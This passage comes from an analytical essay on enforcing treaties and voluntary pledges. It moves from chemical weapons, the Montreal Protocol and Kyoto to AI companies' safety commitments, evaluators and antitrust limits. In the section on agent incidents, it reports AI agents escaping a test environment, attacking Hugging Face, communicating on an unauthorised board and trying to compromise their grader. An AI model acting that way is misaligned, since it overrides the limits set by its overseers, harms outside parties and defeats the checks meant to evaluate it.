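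In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. That autumn Russia ended the investigation too, by vetoing the renewal of the investigators' mandate. It said their methods were flawed. It is hard to know whether its diplomats believed this, but if Russia had expected a sound inquiry to clear its ally, it would have had good reason to propose better methods and keep an inquiry going. Even undisputed findings would probably not have persuaded Russia to punish a government it was fighting to keep in power.

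Other states could still act without the Council. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, after an attack at Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. Reports of gas attacks became much rarer after that, though the government had also won back a lot of territory and had less use for gas. The convention's members voted in 2018 to let their own organisation assign blame. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights there, which can hardly have mattered much to a government already under heavy sanctions.

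### A snapback rule between the United States and China

Under its ordinary procedure, the UN Security Council could not punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement on delegation, because either could veto the penalty. A snapback rule would prevent such a veto, but both countries would have to accept the rule in advance, and there are no earlier UN sanctions on either to restore.

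They could apply the same idea to trade. Suppose Northland lifts some of its restrictions on selling chips to Southland, and in return Southland keeps officers in charge of its air-defence batteries. The agreement could bring the restrictions back 30 days after an inspector finds a breach, unless Northland chooses to keep them lifted. Northland would not need anyone else's permission, but it would need its allies' cooperation if they also made the chips, and they could write the same clause into their own export rules. Southland would know the penalty for cheating in advance, and the penalty would be more believable because Northland had already imposed it once.

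Such an agreement could avoid some of the faults in the Iranian version. If the penalty required a truthful finding of a breach, a suspicious or hostile Northland could not invoke the clause against a compliant Southland. Restrictions could also return in steps, so Northland would not have to choose between ignoring a small breach and ending the whole agreement.

No clause could stop a new Northland government from leaving the agreement and restoring the restrictions while Southland was still complying, as the United States did to Iran. Southland could protect itself by asking for benefits that are hard to take back, such as chips delivered at the start. But Northland could then no longer threaten to withhold those chips.

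Restrictions might also take effect too slowly. Iran took years to accumulate its uranium, and sanctions still came too late to prevent it. Southland could remove the approval step from its batteries much faster, with a software update. Losing chips after 30 days could outweigh the advantage if Southland wanted it for years of peacetime patrols, but if it removed the step just before a war, the fighting might be over before the first restriction took effect.

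## The Montreal Protocol and its trade bans on non-members

A snapback clause binds only countries that have accepted it, so it would do nothing about Westland, the neighbour that never signed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known attempt to make staying outside a treaty costly. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

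### What outsiders could no longer buy

Under the current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Later amendments extended the bans to newer chemicals. Members also promised not to subsidise or insure exports of equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

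The negotiators planned two further bans on ordinary goods. The first covered products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The second would have covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) reports that experts decided the second ban was impracticable and members never adopted it. A customs laboratory can test the coolant in a refrigerator, but it cannot tell from a clean circuit board how the factory cleaned it.

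A non-member can avoid the bans if it keeps to the treaty's limits and submits data that convinces a meeting of the members that it does. The bans also apply to members that have not accepted the limits on a particular substance, but only for that substance. A country that joined the original treaty therefore could not ignore the stricter amendments that followed without facing trade bans.

### Why a demanding treaty attracts few members

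The economist Scott Barrett has long studied what he calls self-enforcing agreements. No world government can make countries join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if no member does better by leaving. This is hard to achieve when countries outside the treaty share its benefits, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten identical countries use a harmful chemical. When a country gives it up, that country loses 5, and each of the ten, including that country, gains 2. If all ten give it up, each ends up with 20 − 5 = 15. But a country acting alone would lose 5 to gain 2, so it keeps the chemical.

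Suppose some of the countries form a treaty and act together whenever doing so benefits them as a group. With three members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth member would raise each member's gain to 3, but it could get 6 by leaving, because the other three would continue. Membership therefore settles at three, with each member gaining 1 and each outsider gaining 6.

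A less demanding treaty could attract everyone. If it asked only for a step that costs a country 1 and brings 2 to each of the ten, all ten would take it, but they would have done so without a treaty. Barrett finds the same pattern in the 1992 framework convention on climate change. In 2008 nearly every country was a member and all members complied, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

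A trade ban can make joining worthwhile. Suppose each country gains 1 from trading with each of the other nine, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that also joins gains 2(*k* + 1) from the reduced harm and *k* from trade with members but gives up 5, for a total of 3*k* − 3. If it stays out, it gains 2*k* from the reduced harm and 9 − *k* from trade with the other outsiders, for a total of *k* + 9. Joining is better when *k* is more than 6.

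| Others already in | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | With ban: join | With ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 18 |

Without a trade ban, a country's payoff is always 3 higher if it stays out. With a ban, joining is the better choice once seven others have joined, but an early joiner does much worse than it would without the ban because it loses most of its trade, so no country wants to join first.

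A minimum participation clause ensures that joining early cannot leave a country worse off. If a treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, a country that ratifies early keeps its trade and pays nothing until seven others have ratified too, and by then it is better off as a member. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions, combined with such a clause, may sustain full cooperation, in which case no country has to restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause. It could take effect in January 1989 only if at least eleven ratifying parties together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances.

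### When members would carry out the threat

The ban in the example also hurts the members. If one country stays out, it loses trade worth 9 and each member loses only 1. If four stay out, each of the six members loses 4, and some of them will want to start trading again. An outsider that expects this has little reason to join.

Members have more reason to maintain a trade ban if trade with non-members would undo their own efforts. If members stop making CFCs but still buy them from non-members, production moves abroad, which economists call leakage. Members' chemical firms then lose sales while the ozone layer barely benefits. A trade ban protects both, so members would have wanted one even if it persuaded no other country to join. Barrett thinks this made the threat of a ban credible, and that the threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. According to Duncan Brack, who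 studied the treaty's trade provisions, negotiators later disagreed about whether preventing leakage or attracting members had mattered more.

Barrett's other example of a credible threat comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after the WTO ruled that they broke its rules. The WTO then allowed the European Union to retaliate with tariffs, and the EU chose goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003. Barrett says that such retaliation harms only the target. European buyers of Florida oranges would have paid more, but the cost to Europe would have been small.

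Climate change is a harder case because a tariff meant to stop leakage would have to reflect the emissions from making each product, which can differ even between identical goods. A blunter ban would be easier to run, but Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that countries that thought the treaty unfair might retaliate. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different fuel demand and environmental damage. It finds that an embargo can hold together an agreement that would otherwise fall apart, but that in other cases it is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

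Nobody can say how many countries joined the Montreal Protocol because of its trade bans, since they had other reasons to join. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, largely through skin cancer, and that replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

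### Payment for poorer members

Joining also gave poorer countries an extra 10 to 15 years to phase out the chemicals and, from 1990, access to a Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries, that covered their costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in June 1991, the year after members agreed to set up the fund, which suggests that the money mattered at least as much as the threat to its trade. A fund that pays out over many years also lets members withhold later payments, which isn't possible with chips delivered at the start of an agreement.

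The treaty's response to members that miss their targets is mild. A committee of ten members reviews each case and makes recommendations to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or, at worst, suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and to receive money. In 2005, China appeared to have used more of one group of CFCs than it was allowed the year before. The members asked it for a plan of action, in a decision noting that the fund had already approved $623 million for the country (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/30*). This approach makes sense if most breaches come from a lack of money or skill, since a country that fears punishment may stop reporting honestly. But it would work poorly against a government that cheats on purpose.

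### The CFC-11 emissions

Members had promised to stop making CFCs by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been close to zero since 2006. Some CFC-11 would keep leaking from old foam and cooling equipment, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or about a quarter.

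Changes in the movement of air between layers of the atmosphere might have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions, but not all of it. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Old foam was unlikely to have started leaking so much faster, so the most likely source was unreported new production.

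The paper showed that someone had probably broken the treaty, but not who. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon reported evidence from 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11 to make foam, in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. It had also bought and tested samples from Chinese suppliers. According to the agency, stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had pushed up the substitute's price, so firms secretly went back to the banned chemical.

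Chinese delegates denounced the report at a treaty meeting in July 2018 and complained of "baseless accusations", according to Yang (2024), *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. By November they had admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak".

In 2019 scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. According to Nature Asia's summary, emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of increases around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They then fell sharply, according to the *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

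| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The Chinese government did most of the enforcement. *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated on China's behalf, describes inspections of 1,172 businesses between August and October 2018. Officials fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of roughly $34,000 each. They also destroyed three illegal plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province, and police arrested several suspects. A group of chemical companies offered up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, more than twice the average fine.

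Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions. That seems right for much of the fall, but the inspections leave a good deal unexplained. Officials found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the illegal plants, while the scientists estimate that unreported production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. NOAA also dates the drop in Chinese production to 2017–2018, so some producers may have stopped before the inspections began. Eastern China accounted for only about 40 to 60% of the earlier rise in emissions. Nobody has identified the sources of the rest, because too few monitoring stations are close enough to other regions.

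The treaty's members do not seem to have penalized China. They asked expert panels to investigate further, urged every country to keep to the phase-out, and had China report on its progress through the fund's executive committee. Japan came closest to making a threat when its delegates said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at its current level if production continued in the countries the fund paid.

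Detection worked well here without a treaty penalty, probably because firms, not the Chinese government, were cheating. The firms gained from the banned chemical, while the government stood to lose its good record under the treaty and perhaps some of its funding. Once the government knew of the breach, it could use its own police against them.

Detection also came late, as the illegal production had gone on for about five years when the 2018 paper appeared. Much of the gas is now in building insulation and will leak out over many years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes were added to such stocks worldwide. The firms had already sold their foam, so a later penalty could not undo the harm.

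In 2021–2022, eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. These emissions are suspicious, but the study found possible sources in other industries, so they do not show that anyone is making CFC-11 again.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries for 2008–2012, and a penalty for exceeding them. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett explained in 2008 that this would deter nobody, because a country had to agree to its own limit for the next period and could insist on one generous enough to meet the penalty without really cutting anything. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward indefinitely.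 The penalty was not legally binding either, because members never adopted the amendment needed to make it so.

Other members could impose one part of the punishment by suspending the offender's right to trade emission permits. But shutting out a large seller would raise the price for every country buying permits, and shutting out a large buyer would hurt the sellers, so the punishment would also have harmed some members that had kept their promises.

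Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25% above the 1990 level, and the government had already given up on the target. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was withdrawing. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in and meeting the target would have required buying about C$14 billion of permits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the first commitment period, so Canada never faced the penalty. Its failure to meet the target had been public for years, because Canada published the figures itself.

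A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced its trade bans on non-members unless it went on obeying the limits. The main advantage of a penalty on outsiders over one that applies only to members is that a country cannot avoid it by leaving. Such a penalty also discourages the kind of lawful exit that weakened the landmine ban, at least where the departing country needs the restricted goods.

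The United States never ratified Kyoto, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without limits. Canada and Japan then made their ratification conditional on more generous accounting of the carbon their forests absorbed. Barrett concludes from this that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial changes all at once, and that doing better on one of these tends to make the others worse. For example, a harsher penalty for missing a target gives countries a reason to negotiate an easier target.

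### A trade ban for agreements on AI

The ban on selling CFCs to non-members withheld the chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate, so it served the treaty's purpose even if the buyer never joined. Members of an agreement on delegation could do the same with some products. If they refused to sell Westland any air-defence batteries that fire without human approval, Westland would have to build its own or keep its officers in charge of firing. This would work only on a country that imports its weapons rather than making them.

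For most decisions, the closer comparison is the abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs. A chair from a factory where an AI system makes all the decisions looks like any other chair, so customs officers could not identify it without inspecting the factory. A trade ban would therefore have to cover what makes delegation possible, most obviously advanced chips, which several proposals would deny to non-members.

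Advanced chips have few producers, which makes a ban easier to organise, and nobody could make them in a small workshop. But a small team almost anywhere could write the software that removes an approval step. A chip ban might limit how many decisions a non-member could hand to AI, but not which ones. Air-defence software may also run well on older chips already in circulation.

The hardest condition for an AI agreement to meet is having a practical substitute for the banned activity. Companies replaced CFCs with chemicals that did nearly the same job. The substitute for letting a machine decide is letting a person decide, which is easy when a company reviews a few software changes a day but very hard when thirty drones arrive in a minute. The gap between human and machine decision-making is likely to grow as AI systems get faster and more reliable. Firms in China apparently went back to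 CFC-11 when the legal alternative became more expensive, and an AI agreement that was easy to keep in its first year could come under similar pressure later.

The effect of a trade ban also depends on how many countries have joined. In the worked example, a hesitant country joins because of the ban, since most of its trading partners are already members. Smaller countries could hardly put that pressure on the United States or China, and a participation clause based on computing power would probably fail unless both ratified. Each would have to join because it wanted the other's restraint. A trade ban could then stop countries like Westland from undercutting them, provided the two powers did not each exempt their own friends.

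## AI companies' promises to hold back

Unlike the governments that joined the Montreal Protocol, competing companies cannot write trade bans against one another into law. Even so, since 2023 the leading AI companies have made several promises to slow down or to keep people in charge of risky work. Most of these promises are in documents that each company writes, interprets and can change on its own.

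### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

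In February 2026 Anthropic adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped the company's earlier pledge to hold back unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. PC Gamer reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with the old policy of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

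Anthropic gave up its pledge to hold back because it expected rivals to keep racing, although none had yet forced it to give up the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, acknowledges that the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen". Nobody had the power to penalise Anthropic for abandoning the pledge.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. By contrast, a state leaving the INF Treaty or the landmine ban had to give six months' notice. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small. Under the current version, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the results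 were safe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The remaining part of the pledge to pause depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has had a similar condition since April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the condition drew immediate criticism. The table lists the terms in Anthropic's policy and in OpenAI's post explaining its own.

| Condition | What the company promises | What a careless rival changes |
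|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends once Anthropic believes it has lost a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does | One competitor without a strong argument is enough to end the promise |
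| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | If the competitor drops the safeguard, there is nothing left to match |
| Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements | OpenAI can loosen its rules, but must first confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and judge that it adds little danger |

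OpenAI also promised that its safeguards would stay at a more protective level after any adjustment, so its clause limits how far it can relax its rules. Anthropic also says in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision to Anthropic.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI's normal requirements apply until it has confirmed that a competitor released something dangerous, while Anthropic's promise to keep up with careful competitors applies only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If Anthropic cannot tell what one competitor is doing, it can proceed as though that competitor were careless. Better verification could therefore make the promise apply in more cases, if the competitors are careful.

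When verification shows that a competitor is careless, these clauses only release the others from their promises. Suppose the six AI companies from the earlier example promise to keep people in charge of designing new models. Each earns 6 a year while all comply. A company that secretly hands the work to AI earns 10, but once all six do so, each earns 5. If the others discover the breach and drop their own restraint, the cheater's earnings fall from 10 to 5, only 1 less than it would have earned by complying. The five companies that complied also fall to 5.

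With these numbers, a company gains by cheating whenever the breach stays hidden for more than a fifth of the time the promise would have lasted, even if discovery is certain. In a one-year agreement, that is about ten weeks. If customers also left the cheater, so that it earned only 3 after discovery, the breach would have to stay hidden for about 22 weeks before cheating became worthwhile. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts before reacting is sensible, but it also lengthens the period in which a cheater is ahead.

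The clauses work better for companies that would rather hold back together than race. Kaplan's remark suggests that Anthropic sees itself this way, since he objected to holding back alone. For such a company, confidence that its rivals will hold back matters more than a penalty, as the Northland and Southland example in the section on Shenzhen showed. But a single competitor that prefers to race can end the arrangement for the others.

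### When has AI taken over the research?

The "highly capable" threshold concerns delegation directly. Anthropic will consider that its models have crossed it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective.

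METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated the pace of AI progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 with deep access to the company. According to thezvi's newsletter post on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

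Cotra may well be right, but Anthropic could disagree because the range starts at 1.3. The policy's baseline for the doubling is also the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much, which may not be the period METR used. In July Anthropic had already narrowed the definition to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. It had a reasonable purpose, which was to identify runaway acceleration. Still, Anthropic decides what the threshold means, and the evaluator can only publish its own interpretation.

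Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was close. Its promise to match its competitors would take effect only if it had strong evidence that Google and the other competitors had contained the risk.

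### The pledges of autumn 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this incident as one reason to slow down. The other was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

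1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

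Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post on X that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Neither man had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

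Employees of AI companies had signed an open letter also called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees cannot commit their employers to anything, so a company that ignores the letter faces no consequence from it, except that the signatories could leave.

The embedded evaluators have more access. By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to tools comparable to those of the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can make METR remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. Evaluators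 in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not.

If METR finds that Anthropic has broken a safety commitment, the arrangement only lets it tell the public. Its public account may also be incomplete, as METR's report on AI-driven research acknowledged that some of the findings that most shaped its view of the risk had been removed. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, largely because both want to protect their intellectual property.

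Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes this as a payment from Anthropic to Accenture, which doesn't match the announcement. The article's broader worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they judge is fair, and the announcement also says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

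On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

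The accord is voluntary and does not ask anyone to slow down or to reserve any particular decision for humans. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or standard way of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", though it imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). If a company ignores its auditor, the accord leaves the matter to that company's own board. The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

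Anthropic went further alone in November. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. The 14-day rule does restrain delegation, though only briefly, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company.

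According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, which had not agreed to slow down, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic is so far holding back without an agreement, but six weeks is not long enough to show how far it would let itself fall behind.

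### How well companies kept earlier promises

The accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. These included promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model). By mid-2024 sixteen companies had signed.

Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and two colleagues graded all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

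These scores measure openness as much as compliance. A company may protect its model weights well and say little about how, because details could help a thief. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders cannot check. The signatories also faced no consequence for a low score, and several of the lowest-scoring companies are large businesses whose customers probably never heard of the commitments.

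### What the agent incidents cost

The Hugging Face attack is the best recent test of whether bad publicity hurts an AI company. It was a safety failure in which OpenAI's agents broke no promise to competitors, so it shows only how outsiders react when a company admits it lost control of its systems.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, slowed its wider development and paused work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The incident also brought OpenAI official scrutiny. OpenAI imposed the pauses on itself, though they may have been expensive.

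Customers and investors seem to have done much less. We would expect this of customers from the argument in the section on merchant courts, since most had no reason to fear for their own data. By late November OpenAI had released new versions of two model families, Astra and Sol (thezvi, *AI #196*). Anthropic, which had also disclosed incidents in which its models attacked outside systems, was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Hugging Face, the victim of the worst attack, was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

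Companies could become less willing to disclose honestly if doing so harmed them too much. OpenAI published a good deal about the July attack, which allowed competitors to learn from it. A company that expected to lose half its customers would have had a strong motive to say less. Embedded evaluators would reduce this problem, because the company would no longer decide alone whether to disclose.

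Employees may be a better source of pressure than customers. Good AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about risks to people who will never buy anything from their employer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

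Amodei is describing his own company's success, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would work best against a company that broke a promise its own staff believed in. But other researchers want to work wherever progress is fastest, and a company that stopped waiting for human approval might attract them more.

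### When the customer objects to the promise

In early 2026 Anthropic lost a major customer, the US Defense Department, because it refused to drop two limits from its terms. The department wanted to be able to use the Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

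On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge in California blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued.

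Anthropic's rivals took the work. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but its clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control, and the department can change its policy. Altman later admitted the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI revised the contract's terms on surveillance.

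OpenAI and xAI breached nothing, because the three companies had never agreed to refuse such work together. If they had, a breach would have been easy to detect, since OpenAI announced its contract itself. It would have been hard to penalize, because the government is the only domestic buyer of such weapons and was punishing the company that held back. The public partly made up for this by downloading Claude, which reached the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, but a burst of downloads gives other companies little reason to give up military contracts.

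### Why rivals may not punish one another

Companies usually enforce promises through contracts. For example, six AI companies could each pay a large deposit and forfeit it if an auditor found a breach. This would provide the targeted penalty that the conditional clauses lack. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would not enforce a contract that violated the Act.

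American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and agreements to produce less. For others they apply the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court saw it as only that, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

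The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this safety defence in 1978, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An agreement among AI companies to do safety research together while each sets its own schedule would be much safer legally, but it would not commit any of them to hold back.

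Punishing a cheater could also create legal problems. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It sent out investigators, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, partly because it acted as a private government with its own tribunals. A group of AI companies that investigated members and agreed to cut off an offender's supply of chips or cloud computing would look similar.

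A company may generally decide by itself to stop dealing with a cheater, as the merchants at the fairs did. This could badly hurt a cheater that relies on a competitor for computing power, as Anthropic partly does on Google. It would hurt Google much less, since Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Companies may also jointly ask the government to act. Congress has protected joint research ventures from the harshest treatment under antitrust law, but Holland & Knight thinks this only partly protects agreements on pace.

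Amodei's essay acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules. He would prefer regulation of all the leading American companies, which would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative replied that his plan would create a cartel of established companies and hurt smaller ones. That is a serious danger if the companies themselves decide who has broken the rules, since they could use the penalty against a cheaper competitor.

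An independent body's finding of breach would make that abuse harder. But a waiver that only let companies agree on a slower pace would leave them with the conditional promises they already have. The waiver would also have to cover the deposits or joint refusals to deal that make a breach costly.

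## Domestic law on automated decisions and advanced AI

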